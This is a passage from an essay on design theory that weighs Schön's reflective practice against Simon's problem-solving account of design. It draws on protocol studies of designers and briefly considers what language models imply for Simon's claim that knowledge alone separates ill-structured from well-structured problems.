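He did the same with a story about mental hospitals, prisons and old people's homes. If such an institution is like a prison that cuts its residents off from their natural communities, the obvious policy is to release them and provide care in the community. If it protects them from a dangerous neighbourhood, as the early reform schools in Massachusetts were supposed to do, they may be better off inside. Or the institution may itself be a community, and its residents would be lonely at home. A planner who saw it that way might spend money improving life there.

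Replacing the metaphor shows that a recommendation that seemed to follow from the facts depended partly on how someone described them, but it does not show that the metaphor came before the recommendation. A health department that already wants to merge its clinics has a good reason to call them fragmented. Schön acknowledged that people take many of their metaphors from social movements. He suggested that the contrast between artificial institutions and natural communities might go back to Rousseau, and that a planner could use it without knowing how she came to do so.

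A metaphor is also only the beginning of a frame. Schön included a dialogue in which a teacher asks a student why services need coordinating. The teacher points out that people get their shoes repaired in one place and their teeth fixed in another, and nobody calls that fragmentation. The student replies that an old person who is blind may need medical care, transport, job training and counselling, and that these needs are connected. When the teacher asks whether one agency ever provided all these services, the student says no, but that it does not matter, because the person is whole and the services should treat him that way. The student has dropped the idea that the services were once whole and, more usefully, applied the idea of wholeness to the person. In Schön's terms, such questioning turns a metaphor into a design structure by identifying which services need connecting and what connecting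 them would achieve.

### Finding values by violating them

Planners may learn what is wrong with a metaphor only by acting on it, however well they question it. Schön called this a frame experiment. They impose a way of seeing on a situation, carry out the solution it suggests, and discover from the results what they had assumed or ignored. When they close an institution because it isolates people, for instance, they may find that the caring community they counted on does not exist, or that care outside the institution costs far more than they expected. Schön wrote that people become aware in this way of "values we did not know we held until we violated them".

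In a conversation with the situation, designers often discover what they value by seeing the effects of a design. The planners in Schön's road example may not have known how much they valued the neighbourhood until the road destroyed it, because people rarely state a value that nothing seems to threaten. Quist's discovery of the nooks was more pleasant and did far less damage, because he made it while drawing on tracing paper.

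Some frame experiments change the aim as well as the means. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön describes an ophthalmologist whose patient had both glaucoma and uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The treatment for each disease made the other worse. The doctor stopped all treatment to see what would happen, and the glaucoma disappeared, which showed that the treatment had been causing it. He then gave very small doses of drugs for the remaining inflammation. He had given up on a complete cure and now aimed to reduce the symptoms enough for the patient to go back to work, since seven people's lives depended on it. Health is the agreed end of medicine, but the doctor could not work out from that how much sight to trade for how much risk. It is unclear from the story whether he had always put the patient's livelihood first or began to when a cure looked unlikely.

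Once people know more about what they value, they may find that their values conflict. Schön gives the example of a public service with limited money, where treating everyone equally may leave nobody with enough help. Centralising the service may make it more efficient but less responsive to local people. The conflict can also be between people with different appreciative systems. "Centralisation" may mean efficiency to one group and coercion to another, so that both accept a plan and discover their disagreement only when somebody carries it out.

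Schön listed several ways to resolve a conflict between values. Someone may invent an arrangement that satisfies both, the parties may decide that one takes priority, or a deadline may force the choice. The parties may also settle for a satisfactory amount of each value without maximising any, which is very close to Simon's satisficing.

### Judging one frame against another

A frame determines what counts as an improvement, so people who ask whether their frame has improved things may just get the answer they built into it. Schön required, at a minimum, that they be able to solve the problem they have set. Petra's frame failed this test and Quist's passed. But a city trying to fix fragmented services could also pass this test by moving every agency into one building, even if the agencies were as bad as before. Schön warned that the metaphor of fragmentation draws attention to the connections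 between existing services and away from their quality, or from whether people's needs have changed.

Schön therefore asked whether people have set the right problem. He thought they ultimately judge this by their appreciative systems, according to how much they value what the frame includes and leaves out. This may well be how people judge, but it gives two people with different values no way to settle their disagreement. It also favours whoever has the authority to say what good judgement is. Schön told Bennett that he looked for a "gyroscope" in his doctoral students, meaning an ability to tell when they had made something good. He checked for it partly by comparing their sense of what was good with his own.

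Near the end of his 1990 chapter, Schön proposed a more useful test for metaphors. He thought a metaphor was appropriate if it led people to consider more and more features of the situation, and more of the values relevant to changing it, while leaving them free to revise the design structure.

The test worked well in a study of teachers at MIT. The teachers watched a videotape of two boys separated by a screen, with one telling the other how to copy his pattern of coloured blocks. The copy went badly wrong, and the teachers decided that the second boy could not follow directions. Then a researcher pointed out that the first boy had asked for a green square, although all the squares were orange. The second boy had used a green triangle, and then shown some ingenuity in making sense of instructions that no longer matched his blocks. The teachers' new frame accounted for the failed copy, as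 the old one had, but it also accounted for the boy's puzzling choices, and anybody could check it against the tape.

Disputes about institutions are harder, because each side notices something real. Planners who see a mental hospital as a prison notice the locked doors, while those who see it as a refuge notice what might happen to the patients outside. By Schön's test, the better frame is the one that can accommodate the other side's observation. A community care programme that counts only discharges does badly on this test, but it does better if it also records where people are sleeping. However, the test provides no way to decide how much freedom is worth how much safety. Schön made the same criticism of utility theory, which provides no way to decide between values that people consider incommensurable.

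A frame that includes more is not always better. Quist made progress by ignoring the contours that Petra had taken seriously, and he would not have met Schön's standard in the first minute. He met it later, when he returned to the contours and found that the building fitted them slightly. The standard therefore mainly helps designers decide whether to keep a frame they have already tried. It offers little help in choosing between two untried frames, beyond the advice to pick one that can be revised. That is good advice for a designer sketching on tracing paper, but when a frame leads to a hospital's closure, the residents may not be able to return.

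### How vague the account is

Schön's account of designers holding a conversation with a hillside can seem too vague to be proved wrong, and his popularity doesn't show otherwise. Malinin, in *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice* (2017), describes *The Reflective Practitioner* as central to the empirical study of designers' thinking that emerged in the 1980s. But Ullmark, in *Research and Design Practice* (2011), observed that researchers had discussed Schön's ideas a great deal without fundamentally questioning them.

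Schön's analysis of Quist's session with Petra is more definite than the metaphor of conversation suggests. He sorted their language into twelve domains, including the building's use, siting, form, scale and cost, which designers use to describe and judge their moves. Quist and Petra often spoke about the organisation of space but mentioned structure only once. They never mentioned cost, which is surprising for a school. Schön took these frequencies as a sign of their priorities at that early stage. Someone else could repeat the count and disagree with him, and researchers later coded designers' behaviour using his cycle.

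If Quist had asked for nooks and a garden-like gallery at the beginning and then judged every move by that list, the transcript would have been evidence against Schön's account of where a designer's aims come from.

A study of engineering students at MIT by Schön and the sociologist Sherry Turkle also illustrates back-talk in practice. The students used two programs. McCavity was a tutor that diagnosed their weaknesses and corrected their errors. Growltiger was a design tool that let them draw a bridge, put a load on it and see how it bent. The tutor mostly bored the students, and they found ways to make it give them the answers to their homework. They learned more from Growltiger, although its developers had not meant it to teach anything. When a structure became stiffer after they had removed material, they wanted to know why, and went back to equations they had treated as formal symbols.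 The evidence comes from observations and interviews rather than a controlled comparison, and the two programs differed in many ways, but it suggests that people learn when they can make a move quickly and see a result they did not expect.

Schön is vaguest about how designers arrive at a new frame. He gives no rule for deciding whether a surprise requires a new frame or only a small repair. He also doesn't make clear why one prototype or metaphor comes to mind before another. In 1990 he acknowledged that there was no adequate theory of how designers form and transform design structures, "not even a serious contender", and called his own comments very exploratory.

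His metaphor of conversation can hide this gap by making the situation sound like a partner who supplies the missing idea. The lines in a drawing are the same for everyone, but its back-talk depends on what the viewer can notice and tends to value. Petra had worked on the same slope for several weeks and had learned from it only that her building did not fit.

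## The dispute over where problems and criteria come from

Schön admitted he had no theory of how designers arrive at a new frame, but he thought Simon had none either. In *The Design Process*, his chapter in Howard's collection, he complained that Simon and like-minded theorists left unexplained "what is most in need of explanation". Simon had already answered part of this complaint in print, though not in anything Schön cited.

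### Schön's three objections

As Schön understood Simon's model, a designer chooses among options by following a rule. Before she can apply the rule, she needs the options, a description of the situation and criteria for judging the results. Schön objected that Simon took these as given, and so could not explain how designers make them or why they remake them partway through a project. He thought the model suited the late stages, when these have settled. His example was a company that has fixed the formula of a fabric softener and only has to choose the perfume. He added that even a finishing touch like this sometimes makes designers start again.

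Schön also objected that the model cannot explain important kinds of learning. It separates producing options from selecting among them, and only selection counts as rational, because only selection follows rules. But designers learn from one attempt what to try next, and sometimes they learn that they have misunderstood the problem. They also get better at designing from one project to the next, which Schön called "deuterolearning", a word he took from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson.

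Schön's remaining objection was that Simon treated design as the work of one mind, when it is usually a dialogue. Several people tend to work on a design, and they often disagree about what the job is. Schön suggested that even an architect working alone is often having such an argument in her head.

The objection about structure matters most. If designers received a complete structure at the start, they would have much less to learn during the work and much less to argue about.

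### How one element changes the others

In the diet problem, a portion of bread costs 0.60 and supplies 10 g of protein whatever else is on the plate. Schön called this complexity additive. He called complexity "figural" when adding or removing one element changes what the other elements do or mean, as changing one note can change a whole melody. The family's house has figural complexity. If the architect gives the grandmother her own front door, her bedroom becomes part of a separate flat and the family's kitchen becomes a place she visits.

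Suppose, for example, that a house has ten optional features. If their values add up, the architect needs only ten numbers to score every possible house. If any feature can alter the value of any combination of the others, she may need a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No client could supply them all, and trying to would mean judging houses that nobody had drawn.

Schön used figural complexity to argue against theorists who treat new options as more or less random changes, some of which survive. One of his targets was the architect Christopher Alexander's story about Slovakian peasants, who made beautiful shawls for generations until aniline dyes reached them early in the twentieth century and the shawls turned crude. Alexander concluded that the makers had never been gifted at inventing patterns. He thought they could recognise a bad shawl and avoid repeating it,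 and that these small corrections had added up over the generations.

Schön replied that recognising a bad shawl is a considerable skill, which Alexander had not explained. According to Schön, the criteria of fit change whenever the design structure changes. A gold thread at the corner may suit a shawl but spoil it after the maker changes the border, because she is then judging a different whole. She also learns as she works, and may try a contrasting colour in one place after seeing it succeed in another, so her next change is far from random.

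But one of Schön's own examples shows that interaction between elements is not enough to refute Simon's account. Schön described a treatment plan for fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). If the patient has never had digitalis, a heart drug, the doctor can give diuretics without worrying about potassium. Otherwise, the doctor must measure it. Schön first used this plan to illustrate a decision process that rules can specify completely. Several pages later, he used the same drugs to illustrate figural complexity. The drugs can illustrate both because anyone who knows how they interact can write the interaction into the rules.

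Schön therefore needs the stronger claim he made about shawls, that a change to the design can alter the criteria for judging it as well as how well it meets them. Even then, he allowed that a programmer might write rules for judging any change to any shawl. But he objected that theorists who spoke of simply "selecting" the good changes had not noticed how much such rules would have to contain.

### How running the maze changes the maze

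Simon compared the General Problem Solver to something moving through a large maze whose junctions are situations and whose passages are actions. Schön noted that a maze's entrance, exit and passages exist before anyone walks in, and that everyone who takes the same first turning finds the same passages beyond it. A person in the maze can learn its layout and get better at exploring it, but the maze does not change. Schön thought the comparison left out cases "in which running the maze changes the maze".

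The phrase can mean two things, and only the second is a problem for Simon. A designer's actions can change the situation she is in, as a chess player's moves do, and Simon had allowed for that. They can also change what she counts as a solution. Once Quist had drawn the gallery, he condemned the administration block for ruining an idea that had not existed when the lesson began.

Schön accepted that people can turn any problem into a maze by giving it a definite structure and sticking to it. In his view, Simon's followers could either limit their model to such problems, which would exclude many of the most interesting cases of design, or apply it more widely and leave the structure unexplained.

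### What Schön had read

The only work by Simon that Schön cites in his notes is a 1971 printing of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. That printing was of the first edition, which included the diet problem and the maze but not the later chapter on social planning. The notes do not list Simon's 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, published seventeen years before Schön's chapter.

This does not make Schön's criticism of the design chapter out of date, because Simon wrote in the preface to the second edition that he had changed the older chapters very little, apart from correcting errors and updating a few facts. But Schön was judging Simon's whole theory by a lecture that began with the simplest case and worked up to harder ones. His summary also made the lecture seem tidier than it was. In passages that Schön quoted, Simon said that actions have side effects, that designers have to search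 for combinations that work together, and that most of the principles for deciding the order of work "do not yet exist".

### Simon's answers

In his 1973 paper, Simon had already rejected the idea that an architect receives her problem complete, because in his account her memory keeps changing the problem space while she works. He also made a complaint about his own field that resembles Schön's. He wrote that researchers in artificial intelligence usually studied idealised problems and left the work of formulating them to informal discussion, though he considered this strategy defensible.

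Simon could also cite a program he had built with his colleague John Hayes that did some of the formulating. It read the instructions for a simple problem in ordinary language and turned them into input for a problem solver like GPS. The program constructed a problem's structure in a small way, but the case is very different from the family's house because the person who wrote the instructions had already decided what the problem was.

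Simon later answered the objection about learning in a chapter on social planning that he added to *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he discussed "designing without final goals" and compared it to painting in oils. A painter's present aims lead her to put paint on the canvas, and the changing pattern then suggests new aims. Simon had in mind plans that people carry out over many years and revise as they go, such as a plan for a city. His painter could easily be one of Schön's examples, since she finds new aims by looking at the results of her own moves.

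Simon thus accepted that new aims can emerge during the work, which is much of what Schön thought the search model left out. The comparison with painting does not explain how a pattern suggests an aim. On Simon's 1973 account of memory, the painter might recognise something in the pattern and recall an aim she associates with it. It is harder to say whether recall is enough to explain a new aim, and Schön never considered this question because he did not discuss the 1973 paper.

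Simon's best evidence against the charge that he confined design to a single mind is the battleship that the Admiralty's departments designed together. But these departments were competing for space in a ship that they all agreed to build, and nobody in Sir Oswyn Murray's description argues that the navy needs something other than a battleship. Schön was thinking of disputes like the one over medical care, where doctors, nurses, unions, insurers and advocates for the elderly may each have a different idea of what the health service is for. Simon's example shows that many people can share out a search, but it is little help in understanding what happens when they disagree over what they are searching for.

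### Dorst's charge of circular reasoning

Simon's answers depend heavily on memory, which turns the architect's vague task into a series of definite ones. He wrote that the architect's problem "soon converts itself through evocation from memory into a well structured problem". In *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, Dorst replied that nothing in Simon's example of the house supports this statement. He thought Simon was restating an assumption that people can only solve well-structured problems.

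If Dorst is right, Simon's argument is circular. Simon assumes that a problem solver can work only on well-structured problems. Designing a house is an ill-structured problem, but architects manage to do it, so Simon infers that they must have converted it into well-structured problems. His evidence that they did so is that they managed to design the house.

Dorst found a second weakness in Simon's conclusion. Simon argued that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of problem, so there is no reason to expect them to need different methods. But they can still differ in important ways without a sharp boundary. Nobody can say exactly when dusk begins, but a driver still needs headlights at midnight. An architect may also take many routine steps while designing a house without the whole design consisting of such steps.

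The charge of circularity is fair if Simon meant to describe what architects do. He introduced his house example with the words "We can imagine a design process", and he reported no observations of an architect at work. His evidence came chiefly from Reitman's study of a composer and Murray's account of battleship design. The composer generated new constraints as he went along, which supports Simon's idea that a problem acquires structure during the work, but does not show that the composer's memory had contained all those constraints beforehand.

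The charge is weaker against the claim Simon most wanted to defend, that programs would need no new kind of mechanism. To support that claim, he only had to describe a process that could do the job with existing parts. An imagined architect is enough to argue that such a process is possible, although somebody would still have to build the system and see whether it worked.

Dorst also argued that two architects with the same brief will each pile "interpretation upon interpretation" and finish in different places. He took this to undermine the idea of one knowable problem at the start. Simon would have accepted most of the argument. He held that how well structured a problem is depends partly on who is solving it, and that architects who do things in a different order will design different houses. Dorst thought problem-solving theory could be kept only if its supporters accepted that designers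 construct a definable problem later rather than starting with one. Simon's account comes close to meeting that condition, because his architect begins with little more than the task of designing a house.

Simon did not explain how design problems are constructed, and Dorst showed that Simon's successors had inherited the difficulty. The design researcher John Gero modelled design in terms of a product's function, behaviour and structure. In his model, designers frame their problems using "design prototypes" from earlier experience. Dorst objected that a neat model loses most of its value if designers must first take the messy and hugely influential step of adopting a prototype. This criticism applies equally to Schön, who also relied on prototypes.

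### Symbols and situations

Other critics thought that Simon's account had a more basic problem than a missing step. From the 1980s, some researchers argued that people mostly respond directly to the situation they are in, and that plans and mental representations explain much less of their behaviour than Simon supposed. Their loosely related views became known as situated action.

Two of these critics, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, made an objection in 1986 that closely resembles Schön's complaint about structure. They accepted that Simon's decision makers cannot examine every alternative, but said that his approach "takes for granted a well-defined problem space" containing the alternatives. For instance, an observer may describe a manager as choosing from a list of options when the observer, not the manager, drew up the list. Winograd had done this kind of work himself, writing a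 well-known program in the early 1970s that manipulated a toy world of blocks. Simon remarked in 1973 that the difficulties of a real robot did not arise in the program because its information about the blocks was complete and accurate.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, called the objection a misrepresentation. They replied that Simon's approach does not assume a fixed problem space or a given set of alternatives, and cited his 1973 paper as evidence. Schön would probably have received the same reply.

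More broadly, Vera and Simon claimed that situated action is compatible with the kind of model Simon had always used, which he and Newell called a physical symbol system. Such a system stores patterns that stand for things, turns what it senses into more of these patterns, and uses them to produce actions. It need not plan. A sensation can trigger an action almost immediately, or the system can alternate between looking, thinking and acting, with or without a long-term strategy. Its picture of the world will be very incomplete and may be wrong. Vera and Simon argued that the machines their opponents had built as examples of situated action were symbol systems too.

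Vera and Simon were right that a symbol system can improvise. But they won part of the argument by defining "symbol" very broadly, as a pattern that a system can use to access something else. On that definition, it is hard to think of a machine that recognises an object and reacts to it without using symbols. In his reply, *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) rejected the idea that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read.

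Both sides could account for the surprises that interested Schön. Winograd and Flores pointed out that a driver normally notices the steering wheel only when something goes wrong. They called such moments breakdowns, and Dorst later identified them with Schön's surprises. Vera and Simon added the case of a driver who has promised to bring home milk and sees smoke coming from his tyres. The smoke is information about the car, but he concludes from it that he will not be getting the milk. He needs to know something about cars to draw that conclusion, so the example suggests that noticing a breakdown and using stored knowledge go together.

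The argument about symbols matters less for design than its participants might have expected, because whether a machine uses symbols does not determine whether it can revise its criteria. Vera and Simon showed that critics were wrong to accuse Simon of assuming a fixed problem space, but when the space changes, its new criteria still need a source.

### Whether more knowledge is enough

Simon thought that the new criteria came largely from knowledge, which led him to suggest in 1973 that there may be "nothing other than the size of the knowledge base" to separate ill-structured problems from well-structured ones. The larger a problem solver's memory, the less structured its problem will look, even though the solver works in the same way whatever the size of its memory. On this view, the programs of his day mainly needed more knowledge to handle ill-structured problems.

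In 2006 Dorst wrote of the research behind this idea that "This approach has failed." The research had tried to build intelligent systems by representing the relevant aspects of the world and writing formal procedures to manipulate the representations. Dorst cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long criticised artificial intelligence. His verdict was reasonable about systems that programmers had built by hand for open-ended tasks, but it is no longer a good reason to think that computers cannot work on loosely specified problems.

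The reason is the success of language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. A user can ask one to plan a house for two parents, two children and a grandmother on a sloping plot, without supplying any of the five inputs that GPS needed. The model will usually suggest a layout, and it may well mention matters the request left out, such as the stairs or a separate entrance. Simon was right to expect that a program with very wide knowledge could do something useful with such a problem.

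The improvement in language models doesn't show that size is the only difference between the two kinds of problem. Developers gave the models more text and computing power, but they also changed how the models work and how they are trained, so nobody can credit the improvement to knowledge alone. The models also differ from Simon's diagram because no programmer wrote a separate problem solver, memory and mechanism for noticing things. Training produced most of what the models can do, and learning on this scale looks like the kind of new mechanism that Simon thought unnecessary. A defender of Simon could answer that a program that responds to "grandmother" with "separate entrance" is doing what he expected memory to do, however it works internally.

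In a note in his 1990 chapter, Schön observed that most of the recent programs that "learn" relied on fixed elements and criteria. One popular kind, for example, strengthened whatever combinations passed an established test. This is still a fair description of how developers train a language model, because they decide what the training will reward. It fits the trained model less well, because in a conversation about a house, the model can propose a new criterion and drop it when the client objects.

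Even so, a model that proposes a separate entrance draws on what people have written about houses and grandmothers, and often on people's judgements of its answers during training. Its success therefore suggests that a designer could find many of her criteria in what other people already know, but it does not explain how those people came to hold those criteria. The family still has to decide whether the grandmother's independence matters enough to pay for a second front door.

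### What is still in dispute

Simon and Schön both described designers whose aims change during the work, but they disagreed about what happens when a designer adopts a new criterion. In 1973 Simon wrote of the architect that "All of the necessary definitory information is potentially available", scattered through her long-term memory. If so, an architect who decides that the grandmother needs some independence already had that standard, and her sketch reminded her of it. Schön thought that designing can also change what people value.

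Some of Schön's evidence fits Simon's account. Schön said people discover their values by violating them, but they can only violate values they already hold. The planners who regretted destroying a neighbourhood may have cared about neighbourhoods all along and failed to think of it, in which case the criterion was what Simon called dormant.

Schön's account fits conflicts between criteria better than Simon's does. A naval officer who has never decided how much speed to give up for armour cannot retrieve that rate from memory. Simon could reply that the officer doesn't need a rate, because he can lower one requirement until some design satisfies them all. But the officer still has to choose which requirement to lower, and that choice sets a priority he did not have before.

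The two explanations have different practical consequences. If a family already holds its criteria for a house, an architect could discover most of them before she draws anything, perhaps by showing the family photographs of many houses. The order of the photographs should not matter much. If the criteria form during the work, the family's standards might depend on which sketch it saw first, and no preliminary interview would have revealed them.

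Simon could still explain that result by saying that each sketch had stirred different memories. Researchers observing a designer can record when she introduces a new criterion and what she is looking at. It is much harder to tell whether she remembered the criterion or decided on it at that moment, and she may not know herself.

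## What studies of designers at work show

Researchers have tried to find out what designers are thinking by asking them to say whatever passes through their minds as they work. They record and transcribe this talk, and the transcript is called a protocol. They then cut the protocol into short pieces and sort them into categories, which together make up a coding scheme. Simon had a stake in this method because he wrote a book about it with the psychologist Anders Ericsson in 1984.

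In *Design*, a review of research on designers' thinking, Visser (2009) counts Charles Eastman, for his studies of 1969 and 1970, among the first to notice that design problems are ill defined. Simon and Schön both accepted this, so it can't be used to choose between their accounts. A better test would apply the same analysis to designing and to another kind of problem solving.

### Post offices and puzzles

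Goel's *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992) reports a test of this kind. It came from research with Peter Pirolli, which the two published more fully the same year. They collected twelve protocols from professional designers and took four protocols of puzzle solvers from a book by Newell and Simon. Goel's paper gives results for three of the designers and two of the puzzle solvers.

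The architect had to design an automated self-service post office for the Berkeley campus, and the mechanical engineer had to design an "automated postal teller machine" to go in it. The third designer, who specialised in teaching materials, planned a package to teach lay people a fairly complicated computing environment. Each had a one-page brief, pencil and paper, and two to three hours. The experimenter played the client and answered every question, but never started a conversation.

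The puzzle solvers were undergraduates working on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 is 10, so T must be 0, and 1 is carried. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. The solver can continue like this for some time, but most people also have to guess and backtrack.

Goel divided the protocols into statements. The designers' statements lasted eight seconds on average. He coded each statement for what the speaker was doing (such as adding, deleting or justifying something), what it was about, and where the knowledge came from. He then grouped the statements by part of the design, such as the roof or the mail storage, and by phase of the work.

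The puzzle solvers produced 41% of their statements by explicit deduction, and the designers only 1.3%. Goel attributes the difference to constraints, which are logical in puzzles but mostly not in design. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but it would be odd to say that an architect has stopped designing because he persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one. Natural laws do constrain designers, since a beam has to hold up its load, but they leave most of the design open, and social and economic constraints are negotiable.

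Goel's designers sometimes negotiated, trying to change what the client wanted so that the task would better fit their own knowledge and experience. By contrast, a student who asked whether D could be 6 instead would seem not to have understood the puzzle. The designers' behaviour supports Schön's claim that designers set problems as well as solve them, though it is a less flattering example than Quist's. A designer who steers the client towards the kind of building she already knows how to design may not have learned anything from the situation.

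Goel also counted the connections people made between the parts of each problem. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, which allows 1,122 connections if each part can affect every other. He made about 83 of them, or 7.4%. One student divided the sum into its six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. The architect could decide whether to connect the roof with the mail storage, but the student could not choose which connections to ignore, because a column that adds up to more than nine always affects the next.

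Simon could say that the architect had divided the problem where the connections were weakest, and Schön that the architect had named what he would attend to. The count is compatible with both readings, and we can't tell from it whether the architect judged a connection unimportant or never thought of it.

Some of Goel's other findings fit Simon's account better. Designers built their early proposals by modifying fragments of solutions to other problems they had met, much as Simon's account of memory would suggest, though Schön's prototypes would also explain this. They also kept and developed partial solutions and seldom threw them away, which Goel called one of the most robust findings in research on design. If that is right, designers may abandon a frame and start again less often than Schön's examples suggest, at least in sessions of two or three hours.

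### Whether design differs in kind

Goel argued against Simon that the difference between the two sorts of problem is "substantive", though he did not claim that they need different mental mechanisms. He conceded that they are hard to tell apart at the level of states and operators, where researchers usually define a problem space. The differences appear only in a more abstract description. For example, the designers' work went through distinct phases, from structuring the problem to settling the details, while the students kept doing the same kind of work until they found the answer.

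Goel's evidence does not undermine Simon's 1973 claim that design needs no new kind of mechanism, because the same mechanisms could solve very different kinds of problem. It does seem to weaken his suggestion that only the size of the knowledge base may separate ill-structured problems from well-structured ones. In the student's arithmetic puzzle, D would still be 5 however much arithmetic the student learned, whereas an architect who knew everything about post offices would still have to decide when the design was good enough. Goel found that designers based this decision on their own preferences and experience, professional standards and what they thought the client expected.

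The comparison has obvious weaknesses. It sets experienced professionals against undergraduates, and five people is a very small sample. Visser objected that the puzzles were short artificial games, taking 15 to 40 minutes, and that the design tasks resembled the sketching exercises set in design schools. Goel had chosen cases from opposite ends of the range and later recommended studying those in between, but Visser knew of nobody who had done so by 2009. Studying how people make a medical diagnosis or plan a family budget might show whether the features Goel found are specific to design or common to almost all problems other than puzzles.

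The sessions also left out much of what interested Schön. Nobody built the post office, so no customer could use it in a way the architect had not foreseen. The client couldn't object to anything unless the designer asked. Surprises could come only from the designer's own drawings or the client's answers.

Visser accepted that design tasks have a lot in common and differ from other mental work, but argued that design also takes different forms depending on the process, the designers and what they are making. She cited the design researcher Ömer Akin, who found that architects satisfice, while engineers choose by more objective methods and may optimise. Studies of engineers and architects could therefore both be right, even if the first made design look like the diet problem and the second made it look like Quist's lesson.

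Visser's review also found that most researchers still accepted Simon's claim that designers satisfice. They had largely given up the idea that designers structure a problem before solving it, because study after study found designers doing both together, setting new goals and redefining constraints as they worked. This finding is a stronger objection to Simon's followers than to his 1973 paper, in which the architect's problem space keeps changing. Visser also thought that Simon had overestimated how systematically people break problems down, which she said they rarely do outside fairly routine projects. She did not deny that design is problem solving, but thought the description was not very informative.

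### Coding for frames

In 1995, Dorst and Dijkhuis used protocol analysis to compare the two accounts directly. They judged each account by how closely it matched the designers' own experience, a standard that tends to favour Schön. His terms refer to things a designer is likely to notice, such as being surprised or seeing the job differently, while Simon's refer mostly to processes she would not notice, such as recognising a pattern that brings a constraint to mind. Similarly, a chess master may feel that he simply sees the right move, even if he is recognising stored patterns. Closeness to experience matters a great deal for teaching design or making tools for designers, but it is weak evidence about what produces the experience.

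Dorst later used the research from his 1997 thesis to explain when each account works better. Designers spent quite some time at the start of an assignment considering what kind of problem they had, especially how free its constraints left them to choose their own goals. Some were comfortable treating the requirements as given, while others immediately imposed a strong frame. Reflective practice described the work best where designers had to rely on their own interpretation, such as in the conceptual phase of many projects. Problem solving described it well where they had to justify their decisions to other people and therefore made their goals explicit.

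Dorst also reported that groups make many such explicit statements to keep everyone on track, and that teams drawn from several disciplines make even more. This makes a team's conversation difficult to code, because people give colleagues reasons they would not need if they were working alone, and the reason someone gives for an idea may not be what led her to it. The transcript can therefore make the team's members look more like Simon's problem solvers than they are. Asking one designer to think aloud may not remove this problem, because the designer is still explaining her work to a listener.

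Valkenburg and Dorst (1998), in *The reflective practice of design teams*, turned Schön's cycle of naming, framing, moving and evaluating into a method for describing how teams work. They tried it on two teams, which showed different patterns of behaviour. They judged it very useful because it described a project briefly while keeping what a reader needed to understand its progress.

The difference between the two teams is some evidence that the categories are useful. The research was meant to help improve teams' work, and categories that gave every team the same pattern would have been too loose for that. But two teams are too few to show which pattern leads to better designs, and Valkenburg and Dorst treated the difference as a reason to look more closely. The evidence that the method works also consists partly of their own opinion of it, and they devised it.

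In Valkenburg's later transcripts, stretches of reflection-in-action lasted between 1 and 45 minutes and averaged 9, according to Reymen's *Research on Design Reflection* (2003), though Reymen warned that the figures might not be representative. Nine minutes is a long time to rethink something without stopping work, and Quist's whole lesson took only about twenty. In a team, reflection is probably more like a discussion than a flash of insight. The figures do not show what share of a project such discussions take up, which would help most in judging how much of design Schön's account covers.

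Reymen notes that the surprise that starts a period of reflection may be a conflict between two designers' frames, so back-talk can come from a colleague as well as from a drawing. Stompff, Smulders and Henze (2016), in *Surprises are the benefits*, used video of an experienced team to study this social side of reframing, which Schön had accused Simon of ignoring.

These studies made good use of the idea of a frame, but Dorst was less impressed by the rest of Schön's theory. In *Describing Design as a Reflective Practice* (1998), Roozenburg and Dorst concluded that framing had proved useful for describing conceptual design. They thought that Schön's greatest service was to defend design in universities that cared too much about knowledge, and that he had described well what practitioners do. But they found reflective practice "weak and fuzzy" as an empirical theory, and they did not think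 its model of reflection-in-action was a radical alternative to the older models of problem solving.

The comparison with problem solving seems fair for three of the four steps. Making a move and evaluating it is very close to generating a candidate and testing it, and naming the relevant factors resembles choosing what to put in a problem space. Framing, which Schön explained least, has no obvious counterpart in GPS.

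### What coding can settle

Researchers can find only what their coding scheme has categories for. Suppose the architect of the family's house says four things while she draws, and two researchers code them, one with a scheme based on Simon's account and the other with a scheme based on Schön's.

| What the architect says | Simon's terms | Schön's terms |
|---|---|---|
| "Her bedroom is two flights below the kitchen." | Testing a candidate | Back-talk |
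| "Old people struggle with stairs." | Recalling a constraint | Naming |
| "She could have her own front door." | Generating an option | A move |
| "So it's really two homes." | Revising the problem space | Reframing |

A researcher using Simon's account and one using Schön's can each code everything a designer says, and each could report that the scheme fits. If two people apply the same scheme separately and agree, this shows that the categories are clear enough to use, but it doesn't show that they match the steps in the designer's thinking.

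A scheme is more informative when its categories can turn out to be empty or rare. Goel's categories could, so the gap between 41% and 1.3% is interesting. Researchers can also look for signs that do not require them to infer what a designer is thinking. Stumpf and McDonnell, for example, detected changes of frame in team discussions from the forms of argument people used.

Even Goel's coding scheme could not separate remembering a criterion from deciding on one. It recorded whether a piece of knowledge came from the brief, the experimenter, an inference or the designer herself. If one architect recalled that old people struggle with stairs and another decided on the spot that the grandmother's independence mattered most, both would be coded as drawing on their own knowledge, so coding more protocols in the same way would not settle the question.

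Experiments might do better, but good ones are scarce in this field. Ball and Christensen (2019) repeated the complaint that much design research lacks adequate controls, which makes its results inconsistent and their causes unclear.

One possible study would ask many architects to rate the same twenty floor plans. The researchers would then randomly assign half the architects to work on the family's house from a sketch of a house that steps down the hillside, and the other half from a sketch with a separate flat for the grandmother. Afterwards, the researchers would give all the architects a list of every criterion either group had mentioned and ask them to rate the twenty plans again.

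If Simon is right and the two groups had only thought of different things, each group should see from the list what it had missed, and their ratings should become more similar. If designing had changed what the architects valued, those who began with the separate flat should still give more weight to independence than the other group, even though everyone now had the same criteria in mind.

People also tend to like what they have made, so a lasting difference might only reflect pride in their own scheme. The researchers could reduce this by including plans for other families on flat sites and asking for the ratings again a month later. If the difference were gone by then, the sketches would probably have directed the architects' attention for an afternoon without changing what they cared about.

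## Ways of reconciling the two accounts

Without such a result, design researchers have had little reason to drop either account, and several have tried to keep both. Some apply each account to a different part of the design process. Others treat Simon's account as part of a larger one, or argue that the two men agreed more than their readers noticed.

### Early and late work

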